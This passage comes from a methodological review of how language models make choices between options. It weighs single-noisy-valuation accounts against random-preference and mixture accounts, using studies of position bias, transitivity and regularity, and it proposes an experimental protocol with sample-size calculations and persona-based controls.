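Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias causes both these failures and the uneven choices between identical portfolios. They report that the menu index covaries strongly with the score on identical portfolios. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B fit this pattern, with scores of almost zero on identical portfolios and the lowest menu indices of the open-weight models. But Gemma 2 scores 0.327 on the menu index even though it treats identical portfolios fairly evenly, and Ministral scores 0.824 despite a severe bias. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24.

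Another reason to doubt that position explains everything is that Buchanan and Foster average the log odds over different arrangements of the options, which cancels out any fixed bonus for a slot. Position can affect the menu index only if the bonus depends on which options are present. The bonus does seem to vary in this way, since their estimates of the bias differ between easy and hard comparisons.

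In their fine-tuning experiments, removing the position bias was not enough to make the odds stable. One version of Llama 3.1 8B learned to treat identical portfolios almost equally, scoring 0.997, but its menu index was only 0.587. A second version, whose training also penalised changes in the odds when a dominated option was added, reached a menu index of 0.800.

Position matters most when two options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster showed the open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same slot both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons where higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 per cent of those where the fitted formula gave both portfolios the same value. Either account can include a fixed bonus for the first slot, as an addition to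 its value or as a feature over which preferences are drawn. But a researcher who ignores the bonus will mistake some choices based on position for preferences between portfolios.

Reasoning before answering didn't remove the bias in the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first option's advantage grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logits.

### The Jev test

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a preregistered test of Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The tasks were classifications with right answers, such as matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 purposes, so the results are about how a longer list changes a model's scores rather than what the model prefers.

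For each text, Rajput and colleagues measured how the log odds between the correct label and its strongest rival changed when they added a third label. They focused on texts for which the first two labels each had a probability of at least 5 per cent. On the two main sets of texts, after correction for run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17, the typical change was 0.20 to 0.23 when the new label was an unrelated news topic, 0.24 to 0.32 when it resembled one of the first two labels, and 0.43 to 0.52 when it paraphrased the rival.

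Unrelated topics received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability. A log-odds change of 0.2 moves a 70 per cent share to about 74 or 66 per cent, and because the added topic takes almost nothing, one of the two original labels must have gained several points. Rajput and colleagues leave a test of regularity, which rules out such gains, to future work, but their figures already imply that Jev violates it by small amounts on many of these texts.

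The paraphrase works like the blue bus. The correct label's average probability fell from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas logit predicts a fall to about 0.49. The paraphrase therefore took its share almost entirely from the label it copied, as in the urn where the two buses stay together. The paraphrase received 0.124 and the original wording 0.236, a difference an urn could allow for by ranking the original higher more often. On this test alone, random preference would look much better than logit, but no urn can explain the effect of the unrelated topics.

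Results from two smaller models suggest where the dependence comes from. Kev-4B scores each label separately and then converts the scores to probabilities, and its odds moved by only 0.01 to 0.03. When Rajput and colleagues listed all the labels in the prompt of Qwen3.5-4B-Base and read off the probability of each name, one extra label moved the odds by 0.70 to 1.10. There, a new option changes the prompt and so can change every other option's score before the softmax is applied.

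The effect on Jev grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical change rose from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label kept the scores nearly constant as the list grew, but the highest-scoring label was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often.

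## Do several orderings predict a language model's choices better than one noisy valuation?

Tests of dominance, transitivity and regularity check for choices that an account forbids. Researchers can also fit rival choice models to the same answers and compare how well they predict answers left out of the fitting. Most studies of language models fit only a single noisy valuation, but Chawla and colleagues compared one with a mixture of several valuations.

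### One valuation for each model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for many later studies. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and averaged over both orders of the options. They then fitted Thurstone's general model with independent normal noise. This model is broader than the additive-noise model because it gives each outcome its own spread as well as its own average utility.

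The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, with a cycle rate below 1 per cent in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that become more coherent as the models get larger.

Even the large models sometimes picked the same letter after the options were swapped. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret picking the same letter both times as expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders counts such answers as an even split, and it made the fitted utilities noticeably better at predicting new choices.

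*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applies the method to all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, collecting ten answers per pair. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies it to 500 concepts but gives every item the same spread, which reduces the method to the additive-noise model.

### What a high accuracy can hide

Mazeika and colleagues measured accuracy by checking whether the fitted utilities picked the option that the language model chose more often. This measure ignores the size of the majority. Suppose a language model draws one ordering 60 per cent of the time and its exact reverse 40 per cent of the time. Every pair then splits 60 to 40, and a single ranking predicts every majority correctly. A single ranking also predicts every majority whenever the model draws one ordering more than half the time, whatever the other orderings are.

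The cycle rate is more informative. With that urn, separate answers about three outcomes would form a cycle 24 per cent of the time. If every choice matched a single ranking with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 99 per cent to produce a cycle rate of 1 per cent. The largest models' choices therefore contained little randomness for either account to explain. This is probably partly because the list includes pairs that are easy to rank, such as a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth.

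Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and set. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a single coherent ranking describes each model's choices well.

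But they collected these choices at temperature zero and without reasoning, so each model gave only its most likely answer, and less common orderings had little chance to appear. Sampling noise therefore can't explain why the rankings got about one pair in 18 wrong. Some of the errors may come from near ties, position bias or an imprecise fit, and others from choices that no single ranking can match.

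Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question whether coherence grows with scale. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and built a "ladder" of seven versions of each, in which the feature that makes the outcome attractive gets steadily stronger. Models preferred the better of two versions from the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time on average. They then had the models compare every version with 30 other statements. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same statement, but this held along the whole ladder in only 59.5 per cent of cases.

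| Model | Ladders in order, no reasoning | Ladders in order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

These failures are not evidence for several orderings. If every ordering in an urn ranks the fifth version above the fourth, any draw that ranks the fourth above another statement also ranks the fifth above that statement, so the win rate can't fall. If some orderings reverse the two versions, the triangle inequality implies that the win rate can fall by no more than the share of draws that reverse them. Large falls would therefore count against both accounts. However, the measure treats a tiny fall the same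 as a large one. A base version of GLM-4.5 kept only 10.1 per cent of ladders in order, although curves that never change direction fitted its win rates closely, with an average R² of 0.964.

### The case against varying tastes

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* argues for a single valuation. It asked language models to choose between two hotel rooms for a user in 240 dilemmas, describing each room by its price, view, floor and other features. Its logit model gives each feature a fixed weight, whereas economists often use a mixed logit model, which draws the weights from a distribution because people have different tastes.

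According to the study, using several orderings is inappropriate for one language model with a fixed prompt and settings, because each answer is an independent draw from a single distribution and there is no population of choosers whose tastes could differ.

The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a language model that drew new weights for every answer would also produce independent draws from a single distribution. The mixed logit formula describes such a language model just as well as it describes a population.

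The logit model fit the larger language models well. Its pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that ignores the features and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study excluded several smaller models because the logit model explained little of their behaviour, they tended to pick the first room, or they appeared to prefer higher prices. These fits can't test the argument about sampling noise, since the main data come from temperature zero. Ten further runs at temperature 0.7 gave broadly similar valuations, but average valuations could stay the same with either several orderings or one noisy valuation.

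The study also shows that one language model can act on very different valuations depending on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated willingness to pay for access to the hotel club was HK$849 when the prompt gave no information about the user and HK$92,562 when it described a business traveller whose company was paying. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. These results don't show that the model switches between valuations when the prompt stays the same.

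### A mixture of noisy valuations

Chawla and colleagues' model allows such switching. It has several components, each with its own values v and tremble rate ω:

P(a,b) = Σ π(k) × [ω(k)/2 + (1 − ω(k)) × L(v(a,k) − v(b,k))]

Here L(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logit formula for a pair, and the sum runs over the components k. For each answer, the chooser draws component k with probability π(k), then trembles with probability ω(k) and otherwise makes a logit choice using that component's values. Chawla and colleagues allow up to five components and use a prior that favours putting most of the weight on a few.

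This model is a hybrid of the two accounts. With one component, it is a logit model with a tremble. With several components, no trembles and very large value gaps, it becomes a random-preference model with at most five orderings. Between these extremes, the chooser draws a valuation and then applies it with noise. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses the same two steps to describe a population of users, and notes that, when the noise is normal, the averaged choice probabilities need not fit the formula for any single type of user.

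Both sources of randomness can contribute to the original 70 to 30 split between portfolios B and A. Suppose a component with weight 0.75 picks B 90 per cent of the time, and one with weight 0.25 picks B 10 per cent of the time. B then gets 70 per cent of the choices overall. The draw of the component accounts for 57 per cent of the variance in the answers, and noise within the components accounts for the other 43 per cent.

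### How many components?

Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to the answers from all four of their tasks and summarised each fit by its effective number of components, exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)). This number is 1 if one component has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 if two split it 90 to 10.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
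| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

A dagger marks a fit whose estimation did not converge properly. The count does not measure how much the components disagree, since two equally weighted components with nearly identical values would still count as two.

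The components are easiest to interpret in the moral dilemmas, where Chawla and colleagues fitted the same model to human answers. The largest human component, with 59 per cent of the weight, tends to spare children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. A second, with 26 per cent, favours doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Gemma 4's single component resembles the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's components match neither. The human answers come from many people, so their components may simply be groups who disagree with each other.

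### Can the fit be trusted?

Different mixtures of logit models can produce identical pairwise choices. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) credits Zhao and Xia with an explicit example from 2019. Such cases may be so rare that they hardly matter in practice. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) sets out a weaker standard for two-component mixtures that allows these rare exceptions.

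Chawla and colleagues therefore tested their method on simulated answers from mixtures they had built. With one component, it recovered the values almost perfectly. In an example with five, true and estimated values still had a correlation of 0.95, and most of the error was in the components with little weight. Recovery failed when there were many similar components or when trembles dominated the answers. Chawla and colleagues report good recovery for up to four components, but describe simulations with only one, two, three and five. The three highest counts in the table, all above 4.4, are close to the maximum of five and deserve the least confidence.

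They also checked whether the mixture was overfitting, since it has 254 free parameters and a single logit valuation of 50 items has 49. They divided the pairs in each task into five groups, held out all the answers for one group at a time, and predicted that group's choice probabilities from a model fitted to the rest. The comparison included a single logit valuation with and without a tremble.

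In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as both single valuations. This is good evidence that a single logit valuation misses real structure in many of the models' choices, because extra parameters that only fitted chance variation would have made the predictions worse.

The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say that the mixture helps exactly where there are several components, and they describe the fits for jokes and populations as nearly single-component. Their counts don't support this very well, since the seven models average 2.31 components on city populations, almost as many as the 2.36 on half-lives.

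The component counts don't closely match the results of Chawla and colleagues' transitivity test either. On half-lives, OLMo 3 has one component and GPT-OSS has two, yet OLMo 3's violations of strong stochastic transitivity exceed the simulated average by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for GPT-OSS. A single component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the mixture doesn't explain OLMo 3's violations. Something specific to individual pairs might explain them, such as the letters assigned once to each pair.

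### Several orderings of the same facts

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", in which competing perspectives contribute to each answer. This makes sense for moral dilemmas, but city populations and half-lives are matters of fact. Even so, four of the seven models have more than two components on city populations, and three have nearly three or more on half-lives.

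Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. Their main example is Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with weights of 29 and 12 per cent, rank it third, while the largest component ranks it forty-first. Qwen 2.5 shows a similar pattern for Louisville. Finding several components is therefore not enough to show that a language model holds several sets of values.

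A mixture of several orderings may fit a language model's choices even when the model has only one valuation. Suppose the model's choices among cities always follow one valuation, except that noise makes every comparison involving Denver a coin toss. A mixture can match these choice probabilities exactly with two equally weighted components that agree about every other city, one placing Denver first and the other placing it last. The effective number of components would then be two, although the model has one valuation that is noisy only for Denver.

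If a language model ranked Denver third in 41 per cent of draws and forty-first in the rest, and followed each ranking exactly, Denver would win 41 per cent of its comparisons with every city in between. With less extreme noise, such as normal noise around a single estimate of Denver's size, its win rate would instead fall gradually as the other city got larger. If each ranking were itself noisy, the two patterns would be harder to tell apart.

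A researcher could also check whether the cities' positions in the ranking change together. If a language model were unsure about three cities independently, and placed each one either high or low, describing its choices would take eight orderings. Giving each city its own noise level would be much simpler. Orderings are a more natural explanation when many items shift together, as children and executives do between the two main human components in the moral dilemmas.

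### Missing rivals

Chawla and colleagues cite Mazeika and colleagues as the most direct example of the approach they reject, and say that it assumes independent, identically distributed noise. But the Mazeika model gives each outcome its own spread, so a violation of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't refute it. For 50 items, it has 98 free parameters, twice as many as the logit baseline but far fewer than the mixture. The held-out test would be more convincing if the mixture had beaten this model too.

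The comparison also leaves out valuations with several dimensions. Two jokes might be easy for a language model to compare if both are puns, and hard if one is a pun and the other is a story. The formula that He and Natenzon study allows for such differences in difficulty, and can explain many violations of strong stochastic transitivity with one set of values.

Chawla and colleagues list correlated noise and comparisons on several dimensions as other possible sources of inconsistency, and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from a mixture of several components. Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable, because correlated noise can reproduce the choices from any urn. Researchers may still be able to learn whether the valuations form a few distinct types or vary continuously. If the importance of a victim's social status varied smoothly from answer to answer, a mixture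 limited to five components would approximate that variation with a few separate values.

### Pooled prompts

Pooling the data could also have created components. Chawla and colleagues fit each mixture to the answers from all four wordings and both orders. Two of the wordings give the language model a role, such as professional comedian for jokes, and the other two do not. If the role changed how the model valued the jokes, the fit could represent the two kinds of prompt as two components, even if the model had a single valuation under each.

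GPT-OSS has an effective count of 2.00 on jokes and 1.99 on half-lives, which is what two equally weighted components would give. Half the prompts include a role, and half list a given item first, so the components might correspond to one of these divisions. The match could easily be a coincidence, since other combinations of weights give the same count.

The transitivity violations persisted within each wording and order, so pooling can't explain all of the inconsistency. But Chawla and colleagues didn't refit the mixture separately for each wording and order, so it is unclear how many components the answers to a single prompt would need. On city populations, Gemma 4 has one component in the pooled data, yet under every wording and order its choices violate strong stochastic transitivity more than the simulations predict.

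## How should an experiment that separates the accounts be built?

Much of the doubt about existing results arises because researchers pooled different wordings, averaged over list positions or offered only pairs of options. A new experiment could avoid these problems by asking one language model about sets of related lotteries. The protocol below is a proposal derived from the theory.

### What each model predicts

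The table uses the earlier lotteries: a certain €50 (A), an even chance of €120 or nothing (B), an even mixture of A and B (M), a one-in-five chance of playing A (C), and a one-in-five chance of playing B (D). The chooser takes A over B 88 per cent of the time. Under additive noise, it has one expected-utility valuation and logit noise. Under random preference, every ordering it draws obeys expected utility, and any tremble has a rate of 2 per cent. The chooser in the last column draws one of several expected-utility valuations and applies it with logit noise.

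| Test | Additive noise | Random preference | Random preference with tremble | Mixture of noisy orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a dominated lottery | Almost half at tiny margins, then a steep fall | Never | 1% at every margin | Falls as the margin grows |
| A over M | 73% | 88% | 88% | Can rise or fall |
| M from the menu of A, B and M | 24% | Never | 0.7% | At most a third |
| C over D | 60% | 88% | 88% | Can rise or fall |
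| Strong transitivity | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Moderate transitivity | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Regularity | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The mixture can raise or lower a probability because its components may disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of draws favour A so strongly that noise never matters, and 40 per cent favour B by one noise unit. Replacing B with M raises A's share of choices from 71 to 75 per cent, because halving the gap affects only the second group. Neither simpler model can produce that rise.

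A low, flat error rate in the dominance test supports random preference only if the mixture tests do too, because a noise model can also predict that rate. Wilcox points out that such a model can include a first stage in which the chooser spots an obviously dominated option, so that only trembles cause errors in those choices. This stage adds no parameters if the model already has a tremble.

Wilcox also describes a test whose results in people have favoured the noise account. It uses pairs in which the riskier lottery spreads out the safer one's payoffs without changing their average. If every drawn utility function is either risk averse throughout or risk loving throughout, random expected utility predicts that the safer lottery will get the same share of choices in all such pairs. In 16 pairs from a 2001 experiment by John Hey, the safer lottery's share generally rose with the estimated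 utility gap, as the noise account predicts. Randomly drawn rank-dependent preferences can also explain this result. Several such pairs would be easy to add to the design.

### Asking the questions

Each analysis should use a single wording of the prompt. Choices pooled across wordings can look like draws from an urn of preferences even when the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Pooling can also hide violations of the urn model. If choices form a perfect cycle under one wording and the reverse cycle under another, pooling the two equally makes every choice probability one half, which an urn can produce.

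This happens in real data. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity. With both orders of presentation, this gave 60 sets of choice probabilities, 12 per model. Only 13 of the 60 fitted an urn of orderings, but when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's sets, four of the five averages did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fitted one, although none of its separate sets did. The averages combined different violations as well as different orders, so the warning also applies to pooling items.

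The experimenter should also show every pair in both orders. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order changed the recovered ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. How to combine the two orders depends on the account. Suppose A is worth two logits more than B, and being listed first adds three. A then wins 99 per cent of the time when listed first and 27 per cent when listed second. Averaging the log odds recovers the correct 88 per cent, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 63. But if the chooser takes the first option on some draws and follows an ordering on the rest, averaging the probabilities is better, because it turns the position bias into a tremble. The analysis should therefore include position in each model rather than average over the two orders beforehand.

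Each question should go into a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. This rules out studying joint choice patterns, which Birnbaum showed by example can matter, so the experimenter could ask for several choices in one reply in a separate condition.

For one-token answers, the experimenter should record token probabilities wherever the provider reveals them, because one query then replaces hundreds of samples. Wasson and colleagues ran Llama 4 themselves and obtained the 20 most likely tokens from Gemini, eight from Grok and five each from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. They left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide these probabilities. The two answer labels together held at least 98 per cent of the probability on average in every model, so the short lists were enough, although in dominated pairs the worse label could be too unlikely to appear.

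Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off because they could not extract the probabilities after the model had reasoned. With reasoning on, the experimenter has to estimate an answer's probability by repeated sampling. One-token and reasoned answers are therefore separate conditions, and the results for one may not hold for the other.

### How many answers?

To tell a probability p from a probability q by sampling, the number of draws needed for each is about

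n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For 0.88 and 0.73, the required sample is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3027 / 0.0225, or about 105 draws per cell, where a cell is one menu in one order under one wording.

The next table repeats the calculation for other splits between A and B and for other tests, again assuming logit noise.

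| P(A,B) | A against an even mixture | A against a mixture with nine parts A | C against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 385 | 113 | 144 |
| 0.88 | 105 | 25 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 84 | 16 | 23 |

A lopsided mixture takes far fewer draws to test than an even one, and a 70 to 30 split still takes many. The experimenter can adjust the certain amount until the model chooses A between 80 and 95 per cent of the time. The main test then needs new draws for A against B. Otherwise, some pairs will have reached that range by luck, and their probabilities will seem to fall when the experimenter measures them again.

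Random preference predicts that A is chosen equally often against B and against M, but finding no difference is only weak support unless the estimate is precise. If both observed shares are 88 per cent with 105 draws each, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about plus or minus 9 percentage points. That excludes the 15-point fall that noise predicts, but not a fall of 5 points, which a mixture with a little noise could produce. Running 20 such tests with a correction for multiple testing would roughly double the draws needed, to about 200 per cell.

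A reasonable first experiment might use 20 sets of lotteries. For each set, the model would see each of four pairs (A and B, A and M, M and B, C and D) 105 times in each order, and the menu of A, B and M 35 times in each of its six orders. That comes to 1,050 answers per set and 21,000 in all, for one wording and one answering condition. By comparison, the experiment with 18 watches used more than 17 million answers per model.

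Repeated draws on one set give very little information about other sets. Suppose the fall from P(A,B) to P(A,M) varies between sets with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 2,100 draws per cell on one set, the estimate of the average fall has a standard error of about 10 points, and further draws would hardly reduce it. Spreading the same number of draws over 20 sets gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. Using token probabilities removes the error from sampling answers, but the experiment still needs many sets.

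Predicting choices in new sets is also harder than fitting choices in the old ones. In Wilcox's simulations, a researcher estimated each person's preferences from 100 choices and then predicted how often that person would choose the safer lottery when the prizes changed. The true choice probabilities could explain as much as 60 or 70 per cent of the differences between people, but the estimates explained barely 10 per cent, even though the simulated people followed the fitted model exactly. A poor forecast from a small sample therefore doesn't refute the model.

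### Data sets with known answers

Before interpreting data whose source of randomness is unknown, the experimenter should check that the analysis can identify the source in four control data sets where it is known, one for each of the four models.

| Model to imitate | How to produce the answers |
|---|---|
| Additive noise | One persona at a raised temperature |
| Random preference | A persona drawn at random for each question, at temperature zero |
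| Random preference with tremble | The same, with coin flips replacing 2 per cent of the answers |
| Mixture of noisy orderings | A persona drawn at random for each question, at a temperature of 1 |

A persona here is a character that the prompt tells the model to adopt. Personas work as controls only if they change the model's valuations, and there is good evidence that they can. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted separate utilities to 6,000 tasks for each persona. The personas included a mathematician, a slacker and an openly cruel character, alongside the default assistant with no persona prompt. No two sets of utilities correlated above 0.51, and the cruel character's correlation with the default was −0.146. When the model was told only that it was a helpful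 assistant, its utilities on 200 tasks had a correlation of 0.975 with those from no prompt, so the low correlations between personas are unlikely to be due to measurement error alone.

These utilities are for tasks, but *More Than Just Style* (2026) used lotteries to compare two personas with contrasting personality types, labelled T and F. In three of the four models tested, T chose the option with less variable payoffs more often than F did. When the prompt stated the expected payoffs, Llama 3.1 8B changed 82.5 per cent of its choices as T and 50 per cent as F. Because personas can react differently to presentation, the controls should use the same wording as the main experiment.

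Ordinary software should pick the persona at random, because language models are poor at randomising on request. In Foster's tests, Nemotron took an action 56 per cent of the time when told to take it with a probability of 1 per cent. Raising the temperature did not make any of the open-weight models match the stated probabilities.

The controls need their own checks. At temperature zero, each persona should rank the options consistently and give the same preference between A and B, A and M, and C and D. If a single persona violates expected utility, drawing personas at random will not imitate random expected utility. For the noise control, the log odds of A over B should equal the log odds of A over M plus those of M over B. Raising the temperature divides all three by the same number, so it can't make them add up if they didn't before.

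The hardest comparison is between controls that match on the original question. Suppose software draws a cautious persona 70 per cent of the time and a bold one otherwise, and each follows its ordering exactly. This mixture then chooses A over B, A over M, and C over D 70 per cent of the time each. For the noise control, the experimenter can raise one persona's temperature until it also chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time. If its log odds of choosing A over B were 2 at a temperature of 1, the temperature must rise to about 2.4. Its choices of A over M should then fall to 60 per cent, and those of C over D to 54 per cent.

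An analyst who doesn't know which control data set is which should be able to sort them, because an analysis that can't do this can't sort the unknown case either. Simulated answers from the four formulas would help locate the fault. If the analysis sorts those correctly but fails on the personas, the statistics are probably sound, and the likely cause is the prompts or the models' responses to them.

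### Fitting models or testing inequalities

One approach is to fit a large model that contains the others as special cases, then measure how much worse the special cases fit. The mixture of noisy orderings is a natural choice. Fitting it also estimates how much randomness comes from each source, which an accept-or-reject test can't do. The simpler models lie at the edge of the larger one, where a weight or a noise scale is zero, so the standard reference distribution for a likelihood-ratio test is unreliable. The analyst can instead simulate data from the simpler model to find how much improvement to expect by chance. For held-out prediction, the analyst should leave out whole lottery sets, because new draws from a set used in fitting mostly test whether the model can reproduce choice frequencies it was fitted to.

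However, the results depend on the formulas, which analysts often choose for convenience. Wilcox wanted to fit random rank-dependent preferences to an experiment with four combinations of prizes. The convenient distributions he found worked for only three, and he left out the data on the fourth. A random-preference model may therefore do worse in a comparison because the analyst chose the wrong distribution of preferences.

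Tests of the equalities and inequalities in the first table avoid most of these choices, but they can only reject a model. Si shows that the standard bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data, fails when the true probabilities are at the limit of what a mixture allows, and uses a corrected method instead. Si simulated 100 people who each answered ten questions about three options, which gave about 333 answers per pair. The corrected test detected the violation in 32 per cent of runs when each probability was two percentage points beyond the limit, and in 76 per cent when each was four points beyond. With 500 people, it detected the two-point violation in 83 per cent of runs. Detecting small violations therefore takes many more answers than the lottery tests do. When there are many sets of options to search, Si looks for violations in half the data and tests them in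 the other half.

Inequalities also can't separate the last three columns of the table when the options are unrelated. Si shows that, with up to six options, a mixture of strict orderings can produce any pairwise frequencies that a mixture of noisy choosers can. If the noise is additive, this holds for any number of options and for larger menus too, because each noisy chooser is equivalent to a mixture of strict orderings. Only related options, such as lotteries and their mixtures, can reveal noise within the draws.

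The best plan is to test the inequalities first, to see whether any of the four models is tenable, then test the lottery equalities, and finally fit the mixture to estimate how much noise remains within each draw. The experimenter should set the order and the thresholds before collecting the data.

### What the results would justify

If the shares of A over M and C over D both fall as predicted, and the model often chooses M from the menu of three, a single noisy valuation is the simplest explanation for that wording and that kind of lottery. If the shares stay equal and the model almost never chooses M, random expected utility with a tremble is the better description. The experiment needs the menu of three because noise that shrinks as options become more alike can also keep the shares equal.

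If the scaled-down lotteries show a fall but the mixture test does not, the likely explanation is an urn of preferences that satisfy betweenness but not independence. If P(A,M) is further from one half than P(A,B), a mixture of noisy orderings becomes a strong candidate, although a single valuation that violates expected utility could produce the same result. A violation of strong transitivity alone would rule out only identical noise.

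All four models could also fail if regularity or the triangle inequality is violated within one wording by more than chance and position bias can explain. This is a realistic possibility, since both models in the watch experiment failed this kind of test, as did 47 of the 60 sets that Wasson and colleagues examined. Each of those sets used a single order, so position bias may account for some of the failures. If the failure is real, adding more orderings to the mixture can't help, and neither account should be accepted just because it fits less badly than the other. The values, or the urn, must then depend on the menu. The experimenter could test this by having the model score each option in a separate prompt. If the violations disappear when choices follow those scores, the other options in the prompt were probably changing how the model valued each one.
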